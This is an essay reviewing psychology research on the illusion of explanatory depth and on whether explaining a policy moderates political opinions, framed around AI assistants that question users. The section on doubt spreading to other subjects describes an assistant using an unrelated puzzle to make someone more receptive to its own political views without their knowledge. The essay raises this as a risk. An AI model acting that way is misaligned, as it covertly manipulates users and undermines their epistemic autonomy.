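# AI assistants that ask people to explain how policies work, and the risk of manipulation

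## What happens when people try to explain how something works

People who have to explain, step by step, how something works usually find that they understand it less well than they thought. Psychologists call this mistaken confidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They first measured it with household objects such as zippers, and later with taxes, health care and climate policy. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that people held more moderate opinions about a policy after trying to explain it. Later researchers have not always been able to replicate this result. AI assistants can now ask very large numbers of people to explain policies. Such questions can help people see what they know and what they have only assumed, but they can also be used to wear down people's confidence for a purpose they never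 learn about.

Imagine a woman who tells an AI assistant that she supports cap and trade, a climate policy under which a government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. The assistant asks her to explain, step by step, how setting the limit leads a power station to burn less coal. She correctly says that there is a cap and that companies need permits, which cost money. Then the assistant asks what happens if a company buys more permits and keeps emitting as much as before. She isn't sure. (The total stays under the cap because another company has sold those permits and must now emit less.) She also can't say who gets the permits at the start or what makes the total fall each year. She still likes the policy, but she says she understands it less well than she had thought.

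Suppose the assistant had instead asked her why she supports cap and trade. She could have answered at once that climate change frightens her, that polluters ought to pay, and that people she trusts are in favour. These may be good reasons, but she could give them without knowing what a permit does.

Asking her to go through the steps is an *explanation request*, a request for a step-by-step account of how a policy or device produces its effects (a mechanistic explanation). Asking why she holds her opinion is a *reasons request*, which researchers often use as the comparison to test whether explaining does anything that ordinary reflection does not. Fernbach and colleagues point out that a reason can appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling. They expected a reasons request to make people look for support for what they already believed, and an explanation request to make them face what they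 did not know.

Explanation requests are quite demanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked participants to "state precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". Someone explaining a quartz watch had to describe every step from one movement of the second hand to the next. Few people ever have to talk about watches or policies in this way.

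### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002, in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarizes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including can openers and zippers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. Most later experiments keep only the first rating, the explanation and the second rating.

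The drop is reliable but not large. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies in Germany with 607 people, which mainly tested whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse and found that it hardly did. In the third study, 242 adults rated their understanding of devices at 4.22 on average before explaining and 3.82 afterwards. In the second, 202 people, nearly all of them students, went from 3.38 to 3.13 after explaining zippers and toilets. Both drops are less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

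A lower rating is not necessarily a more accurate one. Five trained judges read the explanations in these studies and marked them on the same scale. In the third study their average mark was 2.92, so people still overrated themselves after their ratings had fallen. In the second study the judges gave about 3.5, and the students ended up rating themselves lower than the judges did. Explaining reduced confidence in both studies, but it brought people's ratings closer to the judges' only in the third.

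Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as how to cook pasta). Körner and colleagues found the same contrast between mechanisms and procedures. Their participants' ratings fell for zippers, sewing machines and speedometers, but did not reliably fall for tying a tie, cooking pasta or driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg.

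Mechanisms are special partly because people get so little practice explaining them. People often cook pasta but almost never explain how a zipper works, so they have had many more chances to find out whether they can do the first. Procedures and facts also have a clear end, such as when the pasta is ready or someone has named the capital of Peru. An explanation has no such stopping point, because below every step there is another to explain. Someone who says that a zipper's slider pushes the teeth together is right, and may feel finished, but has not explained why the teeth then stay together.

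As with zippers, an incomplete explanation of a policy can sound complete. One example is "Permits cost money, so companies pollute less," which is true of cap and trade.

### Why people overrate their understanding

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people overrate their understanding, and these probably work together. One is that familiar things feel understood. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites an earlier finding that most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or pick out where the pedals, chain and frame of a bicycle go. People see bicycles all the time, and because they can easily bring one to mind, they feel they know how it is put together. Social pressure may also contribute. Meyers and colleagues cite evidence that people overrate their grasp of inflation more than their grasp of the stock market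 because they think they ought to understand inflation.

Another cause is that people confuse what a thing does with how it does it. English makes this easy, because "how does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone who asks this question about a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the sound. Zemla and Corral asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood up or a stapler in six pieces. Students who saw whole devices rated their understanding 5.37 on average, and those who saw the parts rated theirs 4.22. The difference went the same way for every device except a spray bottle. The gap of more than a point is wider than the drop that explaining usually produces, even though nobody in this experiment explained anything.

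That result poses a problem for the usual account of explaining. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, had already proposed that people first rate their knowledge of what a device does, and rate their knowledge of its mechanism only after explaining has drawn their attention to it. If so, the two ratings measure different things, and the drop between them need not mean that people have discovered a gap in their knowledge. But this confusion seems to explain only part of the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism, though the effect there seemed somewhat smaller. And when Meyers and colleagues specified in the instructions for both ratings that "understanding" meant being able to give the whole causal chain, ratings still fell after explaining.

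In *Missing the trees for the forest*, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) argued that the illusion comes from abstract thinking. People who think of an object in terms of its purpose and general character do not notice the details missing from their understanding. In one experiment, people rated how well they understood either how a ballpoint pen works or how its parts enable it to work. The wording about parts produced lower first ratings and a smaller illusion. In another, people first wrote about either *why* they do everyday things such as getting dressed, which encourages abstract thought, or *how* they do them, which encourages concrete thought. This changed the size of the illusion, as the theory predicted, but it did not change people's first ratings, which abstract thinking should inflate if the theory is right.

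The evidence for this theory has since weakened. Körner and colleagues measured how abstractly their participants were thinking by asking them to choose between two descriptions of each of 25 activities (making a list is either "getting organized" or "writing things down"). In two studies, the choices had practically no relation to how far people's ratings fell. They also examined the statistics in the 2010 paper with a method called p-curve. If an effect is real, the p-values of the studies that found it should cluster near zero rather than just under the conventional cut-off of .05. The six p-values they took from the paper did not. Six is a small sample, and a questionnaire is a less direct test than an experiment that changes how people think. Still, abstract thinking is now among the less secure explanations. The ballpoint pen result can be explained without it, since mentioning the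 parts also tells people that the question is about mechanism. Zemla, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, now interprets the result this way with Corral.

The most important cause for politics is other people. *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) reports five experiments with 1,767 participants on issues such as climate change, and compares theories of where policy opinions come from. One theory holds that people have wrong opinions because they lack information, and another that they adopt whatever opinions fit their group. Rabb, Han and Sloman favour a third, the "community of knowledge", in which people base opinions on how much they think they know, which depends partly on what those around them know. Learning that others understand a policy makes people feel that they understand it better themselves. The effect appeared regardless of people's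 party and persisted when the experimenters tried to remove it.

Their other findings are the basis for using explanation requests on political opinions. People's ideology and sense of understanding affected their attitudes, but their actual knowledge did not. How much people overestimated their knowledge also partly determined how extreme their positions were. If a feeling of understanding borrowed from other people supports an extreme opinion, then removing that feeling should make the opinion more moderate. An explanation request seems well suited to this, because people have to produce the explanation without other people's help.

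Experiments that Zemla and Corral review found that people think they understand things better when they have access to the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to AI, saying that people may believe they "know" whatever a search engine or an AI could easily tell them. An assistant that asks somebody to explain cap and trade could also explain it to them in seconds, so it can both weaken and strengthen their illusion of understanding, sometimes in the same conversation.

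### Doubt that spreads to other subjects

All of this assumes that people lose confidence because they run into a particular gap in their knowledge. The woman in the example could not say what happens when a company buys extra permits, so she became less confident that she understood cap and trade. If this assumption is right, explaining a zipper should not change her confidence about snow.

Meyers and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested this in three online experiments, registering their plans in advance. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Earlier researchers had usually asked people to re-rate only the thing they had explained. In the first experiment, the six items were mechanical devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch.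 The second used the same devices and added a comparison group who typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. The third kept the comparison group but used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two political questions: how legal immigration affects the American job market, and how trade with China affects the average American.

Average ratings before and after, on the seven-point scale, were as follows.

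| Experiment | The item people explained | Items they did not explain | Comparison group, no explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | none |
| 2 (327 people) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 (264 people) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People's confidence fell at least as much for things they had not explained as for the thing they had explained. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked how similar the devices were, and similarity made no difference to the drop in confidence.

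The right-hand column shows that people who had only copied out a paragraph about curtains and a desk also gave lower ratings the second time. Being asked the same question twice may suggest that the first answer was too high, or people may think harder the second time. Whatever the cause, any study that has people rate, explain and rate again without a comparison group will attribute some of this drop to explaining. In the second experiment, the copying group's drop was about half as large as the explaining group's. In the third, ratings of the explained item fell by 0.21 and those of the copying group by 0.15, so explaining could account for a difference of only 0.06. These comparisons call for some caution because each person explained only one item and the averages in that column are noisier than the others. Even so, these experiments provide weaker evidence that explaining something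 lowers confidence *in that thing* than that it lowers confidence in everything else. In the second experiment, the comparison with the copying group gave p = .046 for the explained item on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about .09.

In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterward, and their understanding of the other five things lower. The same happened with snow. These people seem unlikely to have found a gap in their knowledge of speedometers and generalized from it. An unpublished 2015 study by Roeder and Nelson, which Meyers and colleagues discuss, found a similar pattern. Explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things about as much as explaining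 a harder subject did. The study also found that explaining a national flat tax reduced people's sense that they understood merit pay for teachers.

Meyers and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. In their linked illusions model, people have separate illusions about how well they understand different things, and failing to explain one makes them doubt their understanding of the others. In the general overconfidence model, people are overconfident about everything, and trying to explain one thing somewhat reduces that overconfidence overall. People judge their knowledge of procedures and capitals accurately, which supports the linked illusions model, because general overconfidence should inflate those ratings too. But the boiled egg result shows that the boundary between knowledge people overrate and knowledge they judge accurately is less clear than it once seemed,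 and the three experiments can't show which model is right.

Dropout may also have biased the results. In both experiments with a comparison group, fewer people ended up in the explaining condition than in the copying condition (156 against 172, then 119 against 145), which suggests that some quit when they saw the task. If the less reflective people quit, those who remained may have been unusually ready to doubt themselves. Meyers and colleagues answer that the effects were smaller in the experiment where more people left, the opposite of what we would expect if dropout had inflated them.

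The difference between insight and general doubt matters in practice when people discuss policy. Insight leaves the woman who cannot say what happens to the extra permits with a specific question, and she can look up the answer and come back more or less confident. If she felt only general doubt, she would have nothing to look up. She would also become less sure about immigration and trade, which nobody had asked her about, and a question about zippers could have had the same effect. The existing experiments suggest that asking for an explanation produces some of each, with more general doubt than researchers used to assume.

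Meyers and colleagues suggest that asking people to explain something could indirectly reduce their overconfidence without confrontation, and that people might engage more readily with information against their strongly held beliefs after failing to explain something unrelated. That sounds harmless in a classroom, but an assistant could use the same effect by opening with a puzzle about helicopters to make someone more receptive to its views on immigration. The person would have no reason to connect the two. It is unknown how well this would work. The experiments measured only ratings given minutes apart, on subjects people had already rated once, and Meyers and colleagues expect the effect to be short-lived.

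### From confidence to opinions

Confidence in one's understanding and an opinion about a policy are different things, and they need different measures. In this research people usually state their opinion on a scale from 1, strongly against, to 7, strongly in favour, with 4 as the midpoint. *Attitude extremity* is the distance from that midpoint, whichever side the opinion is on. Fernbach and colleagues calculated it by subtracting 4 from the rating and dropping any minus sign:

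e = |x − 4|

Here x is the rating and e is the extremity, which runs from 0 to 3. If the supporter of cap and trade rates the policy 6, her extremity is |6 − 4| = 2. An opponent who rates it 2 has the same extremity, since |2 − 4| = 2. If the supporter moves to 5 after trying to explain the policy, her extremity falls to 1, and researchers say her opinion has become more moderate.

The formula leaves out some information. A person who goes from 6 to 2 has reversed their opinion, but their extremity is unchanged. A person who had no view and forms a mild one, going from 4 to 5, counts as having become more extreme. A fall in extremity also doesn't show that the new opinion is better, since someone who understood a bad policy perfectly might have good reason to give it a 1.

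*Issue polarization* is how far apart people's positions on a policy are. It often falls when extremity falls, but it does not have to. If the supporter at 6 and the opponent at 2 both move one point towards the middle, the distance between them shrinks from four points to two. If two supporters at 7 and 6 move to 6 and 5, both become more moderate but stay one point apart. *Affective polarization* is dislike of people who support the other political side. People can disagree sharply about carbon permits and still enjoy each other's company, or agree on nearly every policy and detest each other's party. A question that makes somebody less sure about permits therefore might not change how they feel about the other side.

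*Epistemic autonomy* is a person's capacity to form, examine and revise beliefs using their own judgement, including about whom to trust. *Persuasion* is an attempt to change what someone thinks by communicating with them. It can be entirely open, as when a doorstep campaigner says which candidate she wants people to vote for. *Manipulation* is influence that works by being hidden or by exploiting or misleading a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about exactly where it begins.

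## Whether explaining a policy makes opinions less extreme

Fernbach and colleagues claimed in 2013 that trying to explain a policy lowers people's confidence that they understand it, and that this loss of confidence makes their opinion of the policy more moderate. Researchers who have repeated the work have usually found the loss of confidence, but most of those who looked for more moderate opinions have not found them.

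Much of the research before 2013 pointed against this prediction. Psychologists had found that people who think about why they hold an attitude often end up holding it more strongly, and that people who discuss politics with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. Other evidence supported the prediction, including a 1982 study in which the psychologist Patricia Linville had people judge a chocolate-chip cookie on either two qualities or six, such as chewiness and butteriness. The people who considered six gave less extreme judgments. Fernbach and colleagues thought the effect of thinking harder would depend on what people thought about, and that working through how a policy works would be more like judging the cookie on six qualities than like defending an attitude.

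### The three experiments of 2013

The first experiment had 198 participants, all US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It covered six policies: sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, a higher retirement age for Social Security, a single-payer health system, cap and trade, a national flat tax, and merit pay for teachers. Participants rated how well they understood all six and then explained one of them step by step. They then rated their understanding of that policy again and said where they stood on it and how certain they were. They did the same for a second policy.

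Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on the seven-point scale. To see whether opinions changed too, the researchers asked 87 of the participants for their positions both at the very start and after explaining. The average extremity of their opinions fell from 1.41 to 1.28, a statistically significant drop (p = .016), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Extremity fell for all six policies, though only very slightly for merit pay and Social Security.

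In a before-and-after comparison like this, someone who has just explained the flat tax poorly may feel obliged to sound less sure, and so tone down an answer they remember giving a few minutes earlier. The researchers therefore had the other 111 participants state their positions only after explaining. Their average extremity was 1.19, compared with the 1.41 that the first group had reported at the outset, and this difference was also just barely significant. These participants had no earlier answer to revise, but they may still have sounded less sure out of embarrassment, because they too had just written poor explanations.

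Extremity runs from 0 to 3, so the average would drop by 0.13 if 13 in every 100 answers moved one point towards the middle and the rest did not change. A supporter and an opponent of average extremity would start at 5.41 and 2.59 on the original scale. If each moved 0.13 towards the midpoint, the distance between them would shrink from 2.82 points to 2.56, and they would still disagree nearly as much as before. The average extremity at the start, 1.41, is closer to a mild opinion than to the ends of the scale, so "extremism", the word in the paper's title, describes few of the opinions in that average.

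Fernbach and colleagues also looked for evidence that losing confidence in their understanding was what changed people's opinions. People whose ratings of their own understanding fell more held less extreme positions afterwards, but the correlation was weak (r = −.19, where 0 is no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation between uncertainty about a position and how extreme it was was much stronger (r = −.75). A statistical model in which explaining made people more uncertain, and uncertainty made them more moderate, fitted the data.

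Other explanations also fit these results. The correlations are based on the positions people held after explaining, not on how far those positions had moved, so people with mild opinions may have been more willing to admit that they did not understand a policy. The strong correlation between uncertainty and moderation may also be almost true by definition, since few people who mark themselves "strongly in favor" will add that they are not at all certain. In the second experiment, however, the researchers compared changes in confidence with changes in position, and people who lost more confidence also moderated more (r = −.34).

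That experiment's more important purpose was to test whether any few minutes of thought about a policy would have the same effect as explaining it. Everyone who wrote about a policy in the first experiment had explained it, so the researchers now asked some participants to give reasons for their views instead. They recruited 141 people and analysed the 112 who passed an attention check, of whom 47 had explained policies and 65 had given reasons. They lost the questions about Iran and merit pay to a programming error, which left four policies.

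Again, people who explained the policy became less confident and more moderate. People asked for reasons for their position also lost a little confidence, mainly because some of them could not think of any, but on average their opinions became neither more nor less extreme. However, those whose reason was an evaluation of the policy did become more extreme.

Comparing the two groups requires a direct test of whether the explaining group changed more. A significant change in only one group isn't enough, because two groups can fall on either side of the significance threshold while hardly differing from each other. The explaining group's understanding clearly changed more. For extremity, the test gave F(1, 110) = 3.90, which the paper reports as p < .05. With that sample size, however, F has to reach about 3.93 to pass that threshold, and 3.90 corresponds to a p-value of about .051.

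It should matter little which side of the conventional threshold for significance a result falls on. But this was the paper's only test of whether explaining moderates opinions more than giving reasons does, and a result so close to the threshold is a poor guide to what a repeat of the study would find. Even if the true effect were exactly as large as the estimate, a repeat with the same number of people would reach significance only about half the time.

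The third experiment measured behaviour. Ninety-two people, not counting nine who failed the attention check, gave their positions. Some then explained how one policy, either cap and trade or the flat tax, would work, while the others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. All of them received a bonus of 20 cents, a fifth of their pay, which they could give to a group campaigning for or against the policy, keep, or turn down. Nobody gave to the side they opposed. Among people who had listed reasons, those with stronger opinions were more likely to donate. This pattern was weaker among people who had explained the policy (p = .014 for the difference), and those with the strongest opinions were less likely to donate than people with equally strong opinions who had listed reasons.

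The paper's abstract says that explaining reduced donations, but every participant wrote either an explanation or a list of reasons. The donations would have looked the same if explaining had no effect and listing reasons made committed people more generous. This is a real possibility, because the researchers themselves expected that asking for reasons would strengthen people's commitment.

The experiments were small, and Fernbach and colleagues called for tests in more realistic political discussions. They also wrote that asking for explanations promised to be an effective way of reducing bias. The Association for Psychological Science's announcement, *Extreme Political Attitudes May Stem From an Illusion of Understanding*, was less guarded. In it, Fernbach says that trying to explain makes people "back off their extreme positions", which overstates a change of 0.13 points.

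### Repeating the experiments with more people

*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reported the most direct test of the 2013 findings. The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people. They also ran a close copy and a looser version of the donation experiment with another 343 people. People again said that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions did not become less extreme, and they were no less inclined to favour their own side. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

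Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The 2013 estimate of the extra moderation in the explaining group works out to about 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). If the true effect were that large, an experiment with 306 people divided evenly between the two tasks would detect it about 90% of the time, and one with 405 people about 97% of the time.

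Still, a first estimate is often too high, and a failure to find an effect of 0.38 does not rule out one of 0.15. Crawford and Ruscio therefore also used a test for judging replications that Simonsohn (2015) devised in *Small telescopes*. The name comes from an analogy with astronomy. If someone reports seeing a planet through a small telescope, and a second observer looks at the same patch of sky through a much larger one and sees nothing, a planet might still be there, but it would be too faint for the first observer to have seen it.

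To apply this to an experiment, a researcher works out the smallest effect that the original study had a fair chance of seeing. As FORRT's *Execution of Replications*, a guide for researchers, explains, the usual benchmark is the effect that the original had only a 33% chance of detecting, written d₃₃. The second experiment of 2013 shows how the calculation goes. With 47 and 65 people in the two groups, the standard error of the difference between them, in standard deviations, is

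√(1/47 + 1/65) ≈ 0.191

An effect has a 33% chance of reaching significance when it is about 1.53 standard errors in size, so

d₃₃ ≈ 1.53 × 0.191 ≈ 0.29

The researcher then tests whether the effect in the new, larger study is significantly smaller than this benchmark. If it is, an effect may still exist, but the original study was too small to provide good evidence for it. Otherwise, the new result remains compatible with an effect that the original study could have detected, and the question stays open. Only one of the key effects that Crawford and Ruscio examined passed this test.

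Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that people who justify an opinion come to hold it more strongly. This shows that their rating scales could detect a change of opinion. It also means that the usual comparison, between people who explain a policy and people who give reasons for their opinion of it, favours the 2013 theory. If giving reasons makes opinions more extreme, people who explained the policy will look moderate by comparison, even if explaining had no effect on them. Crawford and Ruscio still found no significant moderation.

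### Whether values explain the failures

Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, and his colleague Vives replied in 2022. As the philosopher Neil Levy describes their argument in *Too humble for words* (2023), people support some policies because of what they expect the policies to achieve. They support others because of a *protected value*, one that they refuse to trade off against anything else, or because support marks them as loyal to their party. Finding that they can't say how a policy works weakens the basis for their opinion only if they support the policy for its expected results. Levy gives the example that if researchers proved that banning abortion led to more abortions, few Republicans would stop supporting a ban, at least in the short term.

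Sloman and Vives tested this with four policy questions. They expected people to judge two of the policies by consequences (canceling student debt and capping the price of prescription medicines) and two by protected values (requiring stricter background checks for buying guns and making it harder to qualify for US citizenship). People's sense of understanding fell on all four, but their opinions became less extreme only on student debt and medicines.

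That pattern fits the theory, but it does not by itself explain why explaining policies failed to make opinions less extreme in Crawford and Ruscio's studies, which asked about the same policies as the 2013 paper, including cap and trade and the flat tax. Policies that people once judged by their effects can become signs of party loyalty, and Sloman and Vives think this happened to these policies in the eight years between the two papers.

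Sloman and Fernbach had made part of this argument before the failed replications. Their book *The Knowledge Illusion* had already said that explaining did not moderate opinions on abortion and assisted suicide, and had attributed this to sacred values, another name for protected values. So they did not come up with the distinction between values and consequences in 2021 to rescue a result. The claim about the eight years, however, was made only after the replications failed. It needs evidence that people's grounds for their opinions on these policies had changed, and nobody asked people for those grounds in 2013.

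The limited evidence available gives little support to Sloman and Vives's explanation. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, Yılmaz (2021) compared how extreme participants' opinions were before they explained anything. The average extremity was 1.48 in the 2013 research and 1.49 and 1.51 in the two main replications. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also nearly the same across the studies. This doesn't refute Sloman and Vives, because people can change their grounds for an opinion without changing how strongly they hold it. But opinions had not become more extreme, as one might have expected if these policies had turned into tests of loyalty.

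Yılmaz also asked Sloman about the evidence behind the passage in the book. Sloman replied that three studies had produced mixed results. In one, explaining lowered both people's sense of understanding and the extremity of their opinions on questions of consequences but not on questions of values, as the theory predicts. In another, people's sense of understanding fell for questions of values but not for questions of consequences. In the third, opinions on questions of consequences became more extreme. One success in three is a weak record for a theory meant to predict where the effect will appear. It also makes the later pattern with four policies less impressive than it looks on its own.

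Four policies is also a small sample. With only two in each group, any other difference between the groups could produce the same result. For example, student debt and the price of medicines both concern household money, while guns and citizenship do not. It is also not obvious which group each policy belongs in. Many people oppose cancelling student debt on principle, because they think it unfair to those who have already paid, and many support background checks because they expect fewer people to be shot.

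The thesis tests the distinction separately, with the advantage that other people had sorted the issues. Yılmaz first had 69 students rate 23 Turkish policy questions, including how far their opinion on each rested on moral conviction. The four moral issues were an abortion ban, a hunting ban, paternity leave and support for Syrian refugees. The non-moral ones included daylight saving time, the age for starting primary school, interest rates and state contributions to private pensions. Each participant in the main studies then received two issues of each kind and either explained all four or gave reasons for all four. The first study had 241 participants and the second had 250. For the second, Yılmaz replaced two of the non-moral issues and made the reasons request less demanding.

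The averages before and after the writing task were as follows.

| Study and type of issue | Understanding, people who explained | Extremity, people who explained | Understanding, people who gave reasons | Extremity, people who gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, moral | 5.41 → 4.83 | 1.98 → 1.98 | 5.18 → 5.11 | 2.03 → 2.11 |
| 1, non-moral | 4.03 → 3.55 | 1.23 → 1.13 | 3.94 → 3.67 | 1.32 → 1.33 |
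| 2, moral | 4.99 → 4.62 | 2.11 → 2.13 | 4.83 → 4.73 | 2.01 → 1.94 |
| 2, non-moral | 4.15 → 3.83 | 1.63 → 1.60 | 4.23 → 4.02 | 1.72 → 1.67 |

Explaining lowered people's sense of understanding in every row. The extremity of their opinions hardly changed in any row, and it did not fall reliably more for non-moral issues than for moral ones, although the theory requires that it should.

The thesis comes closest to a success in the second row. Extremity fell by 0.10 among people who gave explanations, close to the 0.13 drop found in 2013, and stayed flat among people who gave reasons. The difference between the groups was not significant, and it disappeared in the second study. Yılmaz had enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations and acknowledges that the studies could have missed smaller effects. For the moral issues, the thesis also tests whether any difference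 was small enough to dismiss, but the result was inconclusive. These studies therefore count against a sizeable effect but don't rule out a small one.

They also show how hard it is to get people to explain how a policy works. In the first study, 40 of the 102 people in the explaining group gave no mechanistic explanation for any of the four policies. Almost nobody explained all four, and those who explained any usually gave only one cause and one effect. When Yılmaz excluded the 40, the groups did differ in extremity, but on the moral issues, where the theory predicts no difference. Excluding them also undid the random assignment, because the other group still included people who would have failed to give an explanation.

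The 2013 experiments and the later studies both collected answers online, with nobody to tell participants when they had given an opinion instead of an explanation. A human interviewer or an AI assistant could have done so. One could therefore argue that the theory has never had a fair test, because so many people never got far enough into explaining a mechanism to find that they couldn't. But if weak compliance is the reason later researchers found no moderation, it is harder to explain why the original researchers did.

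Sloman has continued to develop the distinction between values and consequences. In Sydney Symposium's *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a talk, he treats them as two *frames*, or ways of looking at an issue, that people can choose between. He says that sacred-value frames make people less willing to compromise and more easily outraged. This is more flexible than sorting issues into those that are about values and those that are not, and it may be more accurate, since the same person can think about guns in either way. It also makes the theory harder to test on existing data, because to predict whether explaining will moderate somebody's opinion, a researcher would have to know how that person was looking at the issue at the time.

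If the account is right, explaining a policy would moderate opinions mainly on questions such as the price of medicines, where people were already open to argument about what works. The method would be less useful for the opinions that worry people most, those on which citizens have stopped listening to each other, because these are the most likely to rest on values or party loyalty.

### Hong Kong and Japan

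The largest study comes from Hong Kong. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, report three replications and extensions with 5,139 people, carried out at different times and covering more controversial issues than the 2013 paper. Opinions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy, the opposite of the original result.

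With a sample of that size, it is hard to maintain that the moderating effect is general and that other researchers had too few participants to see it. But the result doesn't show that explaining makes people more extreme everywhere. Walker and colleagues describe Hong Kong at the time as "postconflict", and a policy question there may have meant something very different from a question about merit pay in Ohio. Explaining could plausibly backfire on a bitterly contested issue, because someone asked to write how a policy works may end up writing why it is right or wrong. They would then be giving reasons instead of an explanation, and the people in 2013 who offered an evaluation as their reason did become more extreme. This is a guess about Hong Kong, but it is consistent with the finding that few of the students in Istanbul stuck to mechanisms.

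*Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* (Hatori and Bhandary, 2024) surveyed 500 adults in Japan in March 2021 about "self-restraint", the government's request that people voluntarily avoid travel, restaurants and large gatherings during the pandemic. It measured extremism differently, by how strongly people agreed with uncompromising statements, such as that stopping infection should come first no matter how much the economy suffered. Participants then wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of self-restraint and of doing without it.

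Neither kind of extremism fell significantly. Uncompromising support went from 4.37 to 4.27 and uncompromising opposition from 3.41 to 3.36. Unusually, people's sense of understanding did not fall significantly either. It slipped from 4.94 to 4.77 for the effects of self-restraint, which they had just written about, and rose from 4.53 to 4.78 for the symptoms of the disease, which they had not. The most likely reason is that people listed advantages and disadvantages instead of explaining a causal chain, and they could do that without encountering anything they didn't know.

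Hatori and Bhandary nevertheless present their findings as support for the theory, because the people who lost confidence also tended to become less extreme. But the survey had no comparison group, and when people give the same two ratings twice in one sitting, both can change together for reasons unrelated to the theory. Someone who answers more cautiously the second time, or who tires of choosing the ends of the scale, will report both less confidence and a less extreme opinion.

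### Disliking people who disagree

Even if explaining a policy didn't change people's opinions, it might still make them more tolerant of those who disagree. A person who has just found that they can't explain their own favourite policy has less reason to think that its opponents are fools. This would reduce affective polarization, which in some ways would be more welcome than a change in opinions, since people could keep their views and get along better.

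*I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018) tested whether explaining policies weakens people's tendency to dislike groups whose political and social views they think differ from their own. In the main experiment, 492 Americans rated how different the views of 30 social groups were from theirs. They picked the three policies that mattered most to them from a list of ten, and either explained those policies or gave reasons for their positions. Then they rated how warmly they felt towards each group, how willing they would be to spend time with a member, and how moral or immoral they thought the group was.

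As intended, ratings of understanding fell by 0.24 among people asked to explain, and they did not change significantly among people who gave reasons. Explaining made no difference to how much people disliked groups different from them. Among political moderates, prejudice (on a scale from 0 to 1) was higher toward the most different group than toward the least different group, by 0.23 for people who had explained and 0.26 for people who had given reasons. Among those furthest to the left or right, the gaps were 0.40 and 0.41.

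An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 296 people, had also failed to show the effect overall, but the effect had seemed to appear among moderates. They noticed this only when they searched the data afterwards, so they recorded it as a prediction, tested it in the larger experiment, and reported that it did not hold up. This was good practice, because an encouraging pattern can easily turn up in one subgroup of one sample.

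Voelkel and colleagues replicated the fall in felt understanding found in 2013. But they asked for people's positions on the policies only once, before the writing task, so their experiment cannot show whether opinions became more moderate. Levy mistakenly counts the paper among the successful replications of the 2013 result when he concludes that most of the evidence supports the moderating effect.

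They also had the dropout problem that Meyers and colleagues faced. Of the people assigned to explain, 41% did not finish the study, compared with 25% of those assigned to give reasons, which may have biased the comparison. Voelkel and colleagues say that a similar imbalance appears in the 2013 research, where the second experiment ended with 47 people in one group and 65 in the other. Nobody knows which direction this bias runs, but the difference in that experiment was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that even a small bias could have changed the result.

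Dropout also matters outside the laboratory. Participants in these studies were earning money or course credit, yet a large share quit when asked for a step-by-step explanation. Those who most dislike being questioned about their politics are presumably among the first to quit.

### What a loss of confidence does to an opinion

There is good evidence for the first step, which is that people usually say they understand a policy less well after trying to explain it. This happened in the 2013 experiments, in the replications by Crawford and Ruscio, in the work on prejudice, and in Istanbul for both moral and non-moral issues. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have reported the same effect with everyday objects, among children and among adults with expertise.

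In the first experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, explaining did not reduce understanding for two of the ten policies, one of which came from the 2013 list. Voelkel and colleagues replaced both before the main study. Giving reasons can also shake people's confidence. In the thesis, explaining lowered understanding more than giving reasons did in all four comparisons, but only one difference passed the strict threshold Yılmaz had set. Some of the drop probably comes from being asked twice, as it did for the copying groups of Meyers and colleagues. A researcher can therefore expect a modest drop, part of which is specific to explaining.

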